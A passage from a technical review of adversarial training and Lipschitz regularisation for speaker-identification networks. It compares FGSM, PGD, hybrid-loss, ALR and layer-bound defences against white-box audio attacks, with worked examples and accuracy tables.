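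Random starts are the obvious next thing to try, since the FGSM formulas in both papers begin from the unchanged recording. They have worked on images but may not work on speech. For a waveform, a random start is white noise, with a level of about 0.0012 when ε is 0.002. In nearly silent bands, the front end turns even this noise into a large change before the attack takes its step. The collapse also depends on the data. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused it by modifying ordinary image datasets with features that help tell the classes apart but are too weak to provide robustness on their own. Speech may contain more or fewer such features than photographs do, and no one has measured this for speaker identification.

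Checking for a collapse, by contrast, requires no assumption about the data. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly fell. Running the same check on a speaker classifier, and recording FGSM accuracy alongside it, would show whether FGSM training had collapsed or had never worked.

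## Adversarial training with several attack losses at once

In PGD training, the inner attack increases only the usual classification loss, so the network trains only on the noise that this loss leads to. Pal and colleagues proposed an attack that increases three losses together, and called training against it hybrid adversarial training. They expected different losses to expose different weaknesses, and a network trained on more varied noise to have fewer weaknesses left. They tested the method in the 2020 experiment that included the FGSM-trained network described in the previous section, with the same speakers and ε as Jati and colleagues.

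### Cross-entropy, margin and feature scattering

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, equals −log p_y for one recording, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the true speaker. An attack that raises this loss lowers p_y, regardless of which other speakers become more probable.

The margin loss comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. As before, M(x′) is the true speaker's logit minus the highest logit among the other speakers. The attack raises

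L_margin = −Σᵢ max( M(x′ᵢ) + κ, 0 )

where the sum runs over the recordings in the batch. Pal and colleagues set κ to 50, so the attack keeps pushing until another speaker leads by 50. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, it has no penalty on loud noise and can use the whole budget.

Cross-entropy and the margin loss differ most when the network is confident. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true speaker's logit is p_y − 1, which is only −0.001 when p_y is 0.999. For the margin loss, the same derivative is −1 however confident the network is.

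Feature scattering uses no labels. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, developed it for images. It compares the network's outputs for a whole clean batch with its outputs for the attacked batch, and the attack pushes the two sets apart. The cost of matching clean recording i with attacked recording j is

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − f(xᵢ)·f(x′ⱼ) / ( ‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖ )

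where f gives the logits. The cost is 0 if the two outputs point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Now give each of the n recordings in a batch a weight of 1/n. A transport plan T is a table whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight moved from clean recording i to attacked recording j. The optimal-transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

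Each row and column of T must sum to 1/n. Pal and colleagues approximate the minimum with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method.

Suppose a batch has one recording by Anna and one by Ben. Attacked Anna has a transport cost of 0.2 to clean Anna and 0.7 to clean Ben, while attacked Ben has a cost of 0.3 to clean Ben and 0.6 to clean Anna. The average cost is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 if each speaker is matched with their own original and (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65 if they are matched crosswise. D is the smaller value, 0.25. If the noise instead gave Anna exactly Ben's clean output and Ben exactly Anna's, the network would misidentify both, but the crosswise matching would have zero cost, so D would be zero. Feature scattering therefore doesn't reward an attack for swapping two speakers in the same batch, even though the swap fully succeeds.

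Zhang and Wang left out the labels to prevent label leaking. They also argued that attacks guided by labels push every example towards the nearest decision boundary and neglect other directions that matter for robustness.

### The training algorithm

The hybrid attack raises a weighted sum of the three losses:

L_adv = β · L_CE + γ · D + ζ · L_margin

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Begin an epoch.
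2. Draw a random batch of recordings xᵢ with their speaker labels yᵢ.
3. Make an attacked copy x′ᵢ of each recording, starting at a point within 0.002 of the original at every sample.
4. Compute L_adv for the batch, move every sample by 0.0004 (ε/5) along the sign of the gradient, and clip any sample that has left the budget. Do this ten times.
5. Compute the training loss w₁ · L_CE(x, y) + w₂ · L_CE(x′, y), which covers the clean and the attacked recordings.
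6. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the training loss, and go on to the next batch.

The starting point in step 3 matters for feature scattering because, if the attacked copies were identical to the originals, D would start at its minimum, where the gradient gives the attack almost no direction. The training loss in step 5 contains only cross-entropy, so feature scattering and the margin affect the network only through the noise they help to create.

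Pal and colleagues set β, γ, ζ, w₁ and w₂ all to 1, but this does not give the three losses equal influence. The margin loss has a much larger gradient than cross-entropy on recordings that the network classifies confidently. The published formulas also average cross-entropy over the batch but sum the margin loss. If the code does the same, the margin loss's effective weight is multiplied by n, the batch size.

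The paper gives no training times. Hybrid training computes ten attack gradients per batch, as PGD-10 training does, and also solves a transport problem at each of the ten steps.

### Accuracy under four attacks

All attacks below are white-box attacks on the waveform at ε = 0.002. CW-40 is 40-step PGD with the margin loss, and FS-40 is the same attack with the feature-scattering loss.

| Training (Pal and colleagues) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-40 | CW-40 | FS-40 |
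|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% | 12.37% | 77.50% |
| PGD-10 | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Feature scattering, 10 steps | 96.12% | 82.85% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
| Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

Hybrid training lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, slightly less than PGD-10 training did. Under PGD-40, its error rate was 21.2%, compared with 24.5% for PGD-10 training. This 3.3-point gain is modest, and Pal and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs. The 75.55% accuracy of PGD-10 training under PGD-40 is far above the 43% that Jati and colleagues measured under PGD-100, a difference discussed in a later section.

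The network trained with feature scattering alone was 96.47% accurate under the attack it had trained on, but only 32.54% accurate under CW-40. Testing it only with feature scattering would have missed nearly all of these errors. Pal and colleagues suggest that feature scattering moves outputs towards some unknown class and does not directly widen the margin between speakers. The feature-scattering attack is also weak against adversarially trained networks. The network trained with PGD-10, which never used this loss, was 96.35% accurate under it.

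A defence therefore needs testing with losses it did not train on. The hybrid network had no such test, because every attack in the table raises one of the three losses in L_adv. Only the number of steps was new in the 40-step attacks, which Pal and colleagues call unseen. The network trained with PGD-10 did face two losses it had not trained on, and its accuracy was almost the same under CW-40 as under PGD-40. Pal and colleagues also report no test with L_adv itself, the obvious first choice for an attacker who has read the paper.

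To see what each loss contributed, they also trained networks with only one or two of the losses. Feature scattering alone gave the least protection under both PGD-10 and CW-10, and the margin loss alone gave the second least. Surprisingly, training on the margin loss protected less well than training on cross-entropy even against CW-10, which itself uses the margin loss. Feature scattering was more useful in combination. The best pair under PGD-10 was feature scattering with cross-entropy, and the best under CW-10 was feature scattering with the margin loss. This fits the argument that varied noise helps, but the differences are small. Cross-entropy alone, which is PGD-10 training, was within three points of the full hybrid under both attacks.

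### Feature scattering under stronger attacks on images

Feature scattering looked much better than PGD training when Zhang and Wang introduced it in 2019. They trained on CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and only one attack step from a random start. Their network scored 90.0% on clean images, 68.6% under PGD-100 and 60.6% under a 100-step attack with the margin loss. A PGD-trained network scored about 45% under both attacks. When they replaced optimal transport with a simple match between each image and its own attacked copy, accuracy under PGD-100 fell to 56.0%.

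The paper that introduced AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), lowered the feature-scattering network's robust accuracy from the reported 60.6% to 36.64%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% in the same evaluation, which reversed the ranking of the two. Most of the difference came from the attack's loss. An improved form of PGD left the feature-scattering network at 64.42% with cross-entropy, 48.96% with a loss similar to the margin, and 37.29% when that loss was aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Zhang and Wang's comparison of matching methods used the weaker attacks, so it may not show that optimal transport improves robustness.

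Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Imbalanced Gradients* how an attack can fail even with a sensible loss. The margin loss has two parts, one that lowers the true class's logit and one that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class. Their gradients may point in opposite directions, and the attack then follows the larger one. In a one-dimensional example, the attacker may move the input from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. The larger gradient leads to +2, where the classifier is still right, although moving to −2 would have fooled it. Against four image defences, including feature scattering, an attack that only raised the wrong class's logit was more effective than one that used the full margin. Ma and colleagues' attack therefore uses each part separately before combining them.

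They name label smoothing as a major cause of this imbalance. Label smoothing trains a network on softened labels that don't assign full certainty to one class, and Zhang and Wang smoothed their labels heavily. Pal and colleagues' formulas use ordinary labels, and their attack takes ten steps instead of one, so the image result does not prove that their networks have the same fault. It is still a good reason to test the hybrid network with attacks on the separate logits, aimed at several rival speakers. Pal and colleagues report no results from such attacks.

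### Three checks for gradient masking

Pal and colleagues did look for gradient masking, using three checks based on the warning signs of Athalye and colleagues. The hybrid network passed all of them:

- Attacks transferred from other networks did less harm than white-box attacks.
- PGD did more harm than FGSM.
- Accuracy approached zero as the attack budget grew.

For the transfer check, they computed PGD-40 and CW-40 noise on the undefended network and on the one trained with feature scattering. The hybrid network's accuracy stayed between 97.06% and 97.58% under this noise, compared with about 79% under white-box attacks. This rules out gradients so misleading that noise made for another network works better than white-box noise. But the transferred noise lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and such a weak attack cannot reveal much. Zhang and Wang ran a harder version of this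 check, with noise from a second network trained by feature scattering. Their network also passed, but a year later AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 36.64%.

A black-box attack that searches for noise directly instead of borrowing it would be a better test, though it might also miss the problem. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested the feature-scattering image network with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss using only the network's outputs. Accuracy was 67.0% under SPSA and 67.5% under PGD, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

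Comparing FGSM with PGD can reveal an iterative attack that gets stuck early. The hybrid network's accuracy fell from 90.06% under FGSM to 78.84% under PGD-40, so the extra steps made the attack stronger, though they may still have missed the most damaging perturbations. The image network also passed this check, with 71.5% accuracy under FGSM and 67.5% under PGD.

Increasing the noise budget can expose an attack that fails however much noise it may add. The rate at which accuracy declines is more informative than its final value, because PGD with no limit also reduced the image network's accuracy to zero. When Gomes doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell only from 67.5% to 61.5% for feature scattering, but from 29.5% to 8.0% for a PGD-trained network. Pal and colleagues plot accuracy under PGD-100 for budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. The hybrid network's accuracy falls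 as the budget grows and stays slightly above that of PGD-10 training. This is some evidence against severe masking, though both curves come from the cross-entropy attack.

A network can thus pass all three checks even when its robustness is greatly overstated. The counterexample of Popovic and colleagues relied on random noise inside the network. The hybrid method adds no such noise, so the feature-scattering image network is the closer precedent. A more direct approach is to check whether the attack itself is working. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) propose six automatic indicators of a failed optimisation, with a procedure for fixing each kind of failure. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas.

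### Later work on the inner loss

Research on images has continued to vary the inner loss. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, reports that cross-entropy remains common and that a well-chosen alternative can greatly improve the result. One influential alternative is TRADES, a 2019 method that minimises

L(x, y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + η) )

Here f gives the class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. According to *SORA*, the inner attack is usually PGD-10 with this divergence in place of cross-entropy. Like feature scattering, this attack needs no labels, but it compares each input only with its own attacked copy, so noise that swapped Anna and Ben would count as a large change.

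*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* has since adapted TRADES to audio recordings that may contain several species, using a single FGSM step as the inner attack to save time. It compares an attack on the network's outputs with an attack on its embedding, the internal vector from which the network computes those outputs. It focuses mainly on accuracy under changed recording conditions, which a later section covers.

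Two recent defences for speaker verification do not change the inner loss. *MDD* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, to detect attacked recordings. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tries to clean the recording before the system processes it. Neither paper tests whether combining attack losses makes a speaker classifier more robust, and no one seems to have repeated Pal and colleagues' comparison using stronger attacks.

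## A Lipschitz penalty on the same speaker classifier

The fourth network in the 2020 speaker identification experiment used a Lipschitz penalty in its training loss, called adversarial Lipschitz regularisation (ALR), instead of training on attacked recordings. Penalising slopes is almost the same as training on one-step attacks when the attack budget is very small. The budget used for speech was too large for this to hold, and the ALR network failed completely against PGD-100.

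### One-step adversarial training as a slope penalty

The straight-slope approximation behind FGSM also gives the size of the worst loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, sample i can add at most ε|gᵢ| to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that sample. Adding up the samples gives

max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ε · Σ |gᵢ| = L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

The worst loss inside the budget is therefore about the clean loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and FGSM noise reaches it. Training on FGSM examples resembles ordinary training with a penalty on that norm. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proves that the two training losses differ only by terms of order ε².

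The norm used in the penalty depends on the norm that limits the attack. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step follows the gradient instead of its signs, and the loss rises by ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. For a two-sample recording with gradient (3, −4), the ℓ1 norm is 7 and the ℓ2 norm is 5. With ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker raises the loss by 0.7 and an ℓ2 attacker by 0.5. Mixing clean and attacked recordings in equal parts halves the penalty, so FGSM training at ε = 0.002 amounts to adding 0.001 · ‖∇ₓL‖₁ to the clean loss.

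This holds only while the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget. If the loss were exactly linear, no attack within the budget could raise it more than FGSM does. On the undefended speaker network, accuracy was 25% under FGSM and zero under PGD-100, so the terms the approximation drops are large at ε = 0.002. That is one reason not to expect FGSM training and a slope penalty to give the same results on speech.

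Adversarial training lowers the average gradient norm over the training data, but the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi therefore added a second penalty on the largest gradient norm in each batch. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. The median distance in the table is the noise size needed to fool the network on half of the images.

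| Training on CIFAR-10 (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi) | Error rate at ℓ2 distance 0.1 | Median distance | Steepest loss slope on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 0.09 | 85.2 |
| FGSM | 24.6% | 0.18 | 35.8 |
| One step along the gradient | 13.5% | 0.30 | 32.1 |
| One step along the gradient, largest-slope penalty, tanh layer | 12.1% | 0.56 | 9.2 |

The error rate on clean images stayed at roughly 4% for all the networks. The last network had a much smaller maximum slope than the one above it and took nearly twice as much noise to fool, but it also had an extra layer that squashes the logits with the tanh function. The effect of the penalty therefore can't be separated from that of the layer using this table. A squashing layer can also cause gradient masking, and the attacks used the default settings of a public toolkit, so the 0.56 may be too high.

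### How ALR finds the steepest direction

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) developed ALR for Wasserstein GANs that generate images. In these systems, one network produces images and a second, the critic, scores them. The theory requires the critic to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) had proposed a penalty that applies only where the norm of the critic's gradient exceeds 1. According to Terjék, that paper also tested a direct penalty on the ratio of output change to input change between pairs of points, but this worked only on toy data.

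Terjék's explanation was that randomly chosen pairs almost never lie along the steepest slope. ALR therefore searches for a partner for each training input. For a recording x and a change r, the ratio is

ρ(r) = ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖₁ / ‖r‖₂

in the version for speakers, where f gives the logarithms of the 251 speaker probabilities. If r_adv is the change that the search returns, the training loss is

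L(x, y) + λ · max( ρ(r_adv) − K, 0 )

The second term is a hinge, which is zero up to a target slope K and then rises in proportion to the excess. With K = 5, a ratio of 4 adds no penalty and a ratio of 7 adds 2λ. The hinge matters because a classifier has to change its output somewhere to tell speakers apart, and a penalty on every slope would work against that. *gard adversarial speaker id*, the code Jati, Hsu and colleagues released with their experiment, builds on Terjék's own implementation and sets λ to 1.

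The search uses power iteration, a standard way of finding the direction that a matrix stretches most:

1. Draw a random direction r₀ of length 1.
2. Move the recording a distance ξ in that direction, and measure how far the output has moved.
3. Compute the gradient of that output distance with respect to the change in the recording, and scale the gradient to length 1. This is the new direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of iterations, usually one.
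5. Scale the final direction to a randomly drawn length, and compute ρ for the resulting change.

As in feature scattering, the search cannot start at the recording, because the output distance is at its minimum there. Because the length in step 5 is random, the penalty is applied at different scales. None of the steps uses the speaker's label.

If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the samples, a small change r moves the output by about Jr. When ℓ2 measures the output distance, the gradient in step 3 points along JᵀJr, so each iteration multiplies the direction by JᵀJ. This enlarges the steepest component more than the others, so the direction improves and that component dominates after enough iterations.

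Terjék's derivation assumes a smooth distance, but the ℓ1 distance used for speakers is not differentiable at zero. He argues that the method still works for distances that, like ℓ1, depend only on the difference between the two outputs. The gradient in step 3 then points along Jᵀ sign(Jr). Moving r to this direction never lowers the slope, but the search can stop at a direction that isn't the steepest, as a small example shows.

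For example, a toy network could have two input samples, a and b, and two outputs, 3a + b and a − 2b. The random starting direction here is (0, 1), which changes only b.

- Along (0, 1), the outputs change by 1 and −2, so the ratio is 3.
- The first output is rising and the second is falling, so the gradient of the total change is (3, 1) − (1, −2) = (2, 3). Scaled to length 1, it is (0.55, 0.83).
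- Along this new direction, the outputs change by about 2.50 and −1.11, so the ratio is 3.61.

With K = 1, the penalty is 2.61. Training would then adjust the weights to reduce the penalty, and the next search would start from a new random direction.

A second iteration would not help, because the two changes have the same signs as before and produce the same gradient. But the true maximum is 4.12, along (0.97, −0.24), and a search from (1, 0) would have found it in one iteration. With K = 4, the search from (0, 1) would find no violation, so the penalty would be zero even though the network exceeds the target.

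ALR is closely related to virtual adversarial training, from which Terjék took the search. Virtual adversarial training fixes the length of the change to the input and penalises the divergence between the output probabilities before and after the change. Terjék shows that, apart from details, this is ALR with K = 0. The penalty in TRADES has a similar form, but TRADES finds its noise with several PGD steps.

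### Accuracy on clean and attacked speech

Jati and colleagues tested the ALR network on the same recordings and with the same attacks as the other three. It was 44% accurate under FGSM, compared with 25% for the undefended network, and 10% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack, compared with 2%. Under PGD-100, both networks had zero accuracy, while the network trained with PGD-10 was 43% accurate.

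The 44% is more than twice the 20% that FGSM training achieved against its own attack. If the loss were nearly linear within the budget, FGSM training should have protected against FGSM at least as well as a general slope penalty. The failure of FGSM training is therefore probably not evidence that smoothing is useless. The ALR network became harder to fool in a single step, and only attacks with more steps revealed how little had changed further from the recording.

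ALR was the only defence in the experiment with a higher clean accuracy than standard training, 96% against 94%. A plausible reason is that the penalty acts as regularisation, since a network that responds less sharply to small differences between recordings is less able to memorise its training set and may do better on new recordings. Terjék cites theoretical work linking low Lipschitz constants to better generalisation. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) proves that models trained with a Lipschitz penalty converge as the training set grows. The rate of convergence suffers from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the amount of data needed rises extremely fast with the number of inputs, so the proof gives little assurance for a recording with 80,000 samples.

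The gain in clean accuracy may not come from the penalty. The ALR network trained for about 2,500 epochs and the undefended one for 30. Two other undefended networks of similar design also scored above 96%, with one reaching 98% in a separate test in the same paper and the other 99.6% in Pal and colleagues' longer run. The 2-point difference is too small to credit to ALR without a comparison to an undefended network trained for just as long.

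### Training cost per step and for the whole run

A Lipschitz penalty appears to need less computation per training step than PGD training. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi made this case for their penalty, which needs one gradient evaluation for the attack, while the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues needed seven. Terjék likewise notes that ALR needs one gradient calculation for each power iteration. The total computation also depends on how many steps the training takes.

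The figures below are calculated, not timed. One pass means running a recording forwards through the front end and the network, then propagating a gradient back. The calculation assumes that every pass takes the same time, that ALR uses one power iteration, and that loading data and updating the weights take no time.

An ALR step needs about three passes per recording, one to find the direction of the perturbation, one for the clean recording and one for the perturbed copy. A PGD-10 step needs about twelve, ten for the attack and two to train on the clean and attacked versions. An FGSM step needs three. These counts assume that the program attacks every recording and trains on both versions.

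The released code probably does less computation than that. It sets the parameter "ratio" to 0.5 for PGD training. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library the code is based on, this is the share of each batch that attacked copies replace. Only half of the recordings would then need an attack, and the program would train on one version of each. A PGD-10 step would average six passes per recording, and an FGSM step would average 1.5.

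| Training | Epochs | Passes per recording, all attacked | Total | Passes per recording, half attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| FGSM | 30 | 3 | 90 | 1.5 | 45 |
| PGD-10 | 30 | 12 | 360 | 6 | 180 |
| ALR | 2,500 | 3 | 7,500 | 3 | 7,500 |

The two counts are the same for standard training and ALR, which use no attacked copies. The 2,500 epochs come from 500,000 weight updates of 128 recordings each.

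Each ALR step takes between a quarter and a half as much computation as a step of PGD-10 training, depending on how it is counted. The whole ALR run took roughly 20 times as much computation as the PGD-10 run by the lower count and 40 times as much by the higher. That computation would have allowed a far stronger inner attack. Even with every recording attacked, 30 epochs of PGD-100 training would take 30 × 102 = 3,060 passes per recording, less than half of what the ALR run used.

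ALR may not need this many epochs. The code sets a fixed number of updates, and the network may have reached its final accuracy long before the end. To match the total computation of PGD-10 training, ALR would have to converge within 120 epochs by the first count or 60 by the second. Measuring accuracy during training would show when it converges. Accuracy would have to be measured both on clean recordings and under PGD, since a network can reach good clean accuracy well before the penalty has had its full effect.

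More power iterations would add computation to each step. Five would need about seven passes per recording, more than the lower estimate for PGD-10. The penalty's lower computation per step therefore depends on a very short search, which is also one of its weaknesses.

### Why PGD-100 still succeeds

No experiment has isolated why the ALR network scored zero under PGD-100, but the score puts a lower limit on how steep the network remained. If the network gives the true speaker of a recording a probability of 99%, every other speaker has at most 1%, so an attack has to close a gap in log-probability of at least ln 99, or about 4.6. In five seconds of LibriSpeech audio, noise within ±0.002 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.002 × √80,000, or about 0.57. A successful attack on this recording therefore implies a ratio ρ of at least 4.6/0.57, or about 8. If the network was often that confident, it had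 slopes of 8 or more around most of the test recordings.

One explanation is that the search missed them. Terjék calls his approximation "crude and cheap". On a toy problem with two input dimensions, he tried zero, one and five iterations and judged five the best. With 80,000 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular steep direction, and one iteration may not turn it far enough. He advises tuning the method by counting how many examples in each batch violate the target. A low count can mean that the network has become smooth or that the search is missing violations, much as a failed attack can make a network look robust.

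The penalty also covers very little of the space that an attacker can use. Each search yields one pair of points, the recording and one partner, and the penalty constrains only the change between them. The network's output can change slowly between those points but quickly a little further along or off to one side. PGD, unlike FGSM, can follow a slope that the gradient at the original recording does not show, which fits their respective scores of zero and 44%. Finlay, Calder and colleagues warn that the largest gradient norm on the training data can grossly underestimate the true Lipschitz constant. After 2,500 epochs, the network may also have become smoother around its training recordings than around the test recordings.

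Even the slopes that ALR finds may stay above the target, because training keeps a steep slope if it lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the hinge penalty. In Terjék's image experiments, the target was 1 and λ was 100, yet the critic's gradient norms settled at about 5. The speaker network used λ = 1, but the two λ values are not directly comparable because the losses differ.

The penalty and the attack also used different norms. ALR measured the change in the recording with ℓ2, but PGD-100 had an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for any two gradients with an ℓ2 norm of 1, even if an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit one far more than the other. If the gradient depends on a single sample, an attacker with ε = 0.002 can raise the loss by 0.002. If it spreads evenly over 80,000 samples, the same attacker can raise the loss by 0.57, or 283 times as much. By the first-order argument,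 a penalty against an ℓ∞ attacker should use the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is 1 in the first case and 283 in the second.

A low enough ℓ2 slope would still have protected confident predictions. If ρ had stayed below 1 everywhere within 0.57 of a recording, no noise within the budget could have changed a prediction made with 99% confidence. The mismatch makes the penalty inefficient against this attacker, but it would not matter if ALR enforced a low limit on the slope.

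Measuring the output with ℓ1 may direct the search away from the most useful attacks. When the network is almost certain of the speaker, slightly lowering the true speaker's logit raises the log-probabilities of all 250 others by nearly the same amount, and ℓ1 adds up these changes. Raising one rival's logit by the same amount changes little except that rival's log-probability, so it counts for about 1/250 as much. The search therefore favours directions that shift many speakers at once, and it could miss a direction that quickly raises one rival above the true speaker, which is all an attacker needs.

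These explanations lead to different tests. Rerunning the search on the trained network with many iterations and several random starts would show whether training had missed steep slopes at the recordings themselves. Measuring ρ along the path that PGD takes would show whether the steep part lies further from them. If both tests gave ratios that the original search had also found, the penalty was probably too weak to lower them.

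### Later work on audio

No later experiment seems to have tested ALR, or another penalty that searches for the steepest direction, on an attacked speech or audio classifier. In the larger studies of speaker recognition, Joshi and colleagues compared adversarial training with four defences that preprocess the recording, and Chen and colleagues tested transformations of the recording or its features on networks with and without adversarial training. The nearest recent work on audio, *LipsAM* (2026), builds Lipschitz-continuous networks to make an iterative method for recovering audio signals converge.

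The 2019 speaker verification study that trained on FGSM examples had already used a related method, generating examples with the smoothness measure from virtual adversarial training. That method's target slope, however, was effectively zero.

The zero under PGD-100 rules out this version of ALR as a replacement for PGD training, but leaves open whether a slope penalty could improve PGD training when added to it. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) combines adversarial training with a penalty on layers that have a large Lipschitz constant, and reports a consistent gain over adversarial training alone under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks of several sizes. Jati and colleagues trained their PGD and ALR networks separately. Combining the two would add one pass for the search and one for the partner, so a PGD-10 step would take about 14 passes per recording instead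 of about 12.

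## Cheaper Lipschitz penalties and networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound

ALR uses part of every training step to search for a steep direction, and the network's actual Lipschitz constant is still unknown when training ends. Penalising the slope towards a random neighbour removes the search. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of every layer gives a known upper bound for the whole network, which makes it possible to compute a robustness certificate for each recording. Both methods come from image research, and the log-mel front end makes layer bounds hard to use on audio.

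### A random neighbour instead of a search

Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to each training input x to get a neighbour y. They then penalise the network if it moves the two too far apart:

L_Lipschitz = max( D(φ(x), φ(y)) − L · d(x, y), 0 )

Here φ is a deep network that turns an input into an embedding, d is the distance between inputs, D is the distance between embeddings, and L is the target Lipschitz constant. Khalid and Paaßen used squared Euclidean distance for both, set L to 1 and gave the penalty a weight of 10. If the noise has a squared length of 4 and moves the embedding by a squared distance of 9, the penalty is 5 and adds 50 to the training loss. The program draws new neighbours for every batch.

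Counting passes the same way as for ALR, this takes two per recording, one for x and one for y, because it doesn't need the pass that ALR uses for its search.

The embedding goes to a classifier called generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which stores one or more typical points, or prototypes, for each class and picks the class of the nearest one. Such a classifier can be robust to changes in the embedding, and a short proof extends this robustness to changes in the input. Suppose that no change of size ε or less to the embedding of x alters the classifier's answer, and that φ is L-Lipschitz around x. For any y within ε/L of x,

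D(φ(x), φ(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) ≤ L · ε/L = ε

so the classifier gives y the same class as x. An ε-robust classifier behind an L-Lipschitz network is therefore ε/L-robust. If the prototypes of two classes lie at 0 and 10 on a line, the boundary is at 5, and an embedding at 2 can move by almost 3 without changing class. With L = 2, the input can change by almost 1.5.

Khalid and Paaßen call their theorem "somewhat trivial", but its condition is hard to meet. The Lipschitz inequality must hold for every y within the radius, whereas training checks one random y at a time. Like the random starting directions in ALR's search, the direction to a random y will almost never be a steep one. Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 dimensions. If a network had a slope of 73 along one direction and were flat along all others, 99.7% of random neighbours would show a slope below 1 and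 incur no penalty. An attacker who computes gradients would find the steep direction immediately. The method therefore gives no certificate, even though the theorem is correct.

The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class selection from ImageNet). Clean accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and 70% on the other two, with or without the penalty. Under FGSM, GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most accurate, often by more than a standard deviation. GLVQ without the penalty came second, ahead of a penalised network with an ordinary last layer. That ranking is discouraging for speaker classification, where networks usually have an ordinary last layer. Such networks may do worse because the penalty covers only the embedding, so the last layer can still magnify small changes.

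Khalid and Paaßen tested only FGSM and did not compare against an adversarially trained network. The ALR speaker network also beat the undefended one under FGSM, but PGD-100 reduced the accuracy of both to zero. Khalid and Paaßen concede that even under FGSM, changes a person would ignore altered predictions on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

### Bounding every layer

A network is a chain of functions, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its layers. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

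For an ordinary trained network, this product is usually far too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double the length of some input give a bound of 1,024, even though there may be no input that all ten would double. The designer therefore has to limit how much the layers can stretch their inputs during training. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, sorts the methods by where they impose the limit.

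Parseval networks, an early method from 2017, add the penalty (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each layer, where W is the layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal, meaning it preserves the length of every input. Training balances the penalty against the classification loss, so the weights end up close to orthogonal, but the Lipschitz bound is not guaranteed.

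Most current methods build the limit into the network by training unconstrained parameters θ and computing each weight matrix W from them with a formula that keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. One formula divides θ by its largest singular value. Another takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. These formulas add computation to every training step, but the designer can usually store the final W, so the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

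A third option is to start training with orthogonal weight matrices and change the optimiser so that each update moves along the surface such matrices form, so they stay orthogonal. This keeps the bound exact but works only for matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no version that acts directly on convolution kernels, the small filters that most audio classifiers slide along the spectrogram.

They also explain why attention layers, which transformers use to compare every part of the input with every other, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies the input by weights computed from that same input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Replacement layers with finite constants exist, but the tutorial reports no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. This rules out the approach for many current speech models, but not for the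 small convolutional network in the speaker identification experiment.

### The certificate for a three-second recording

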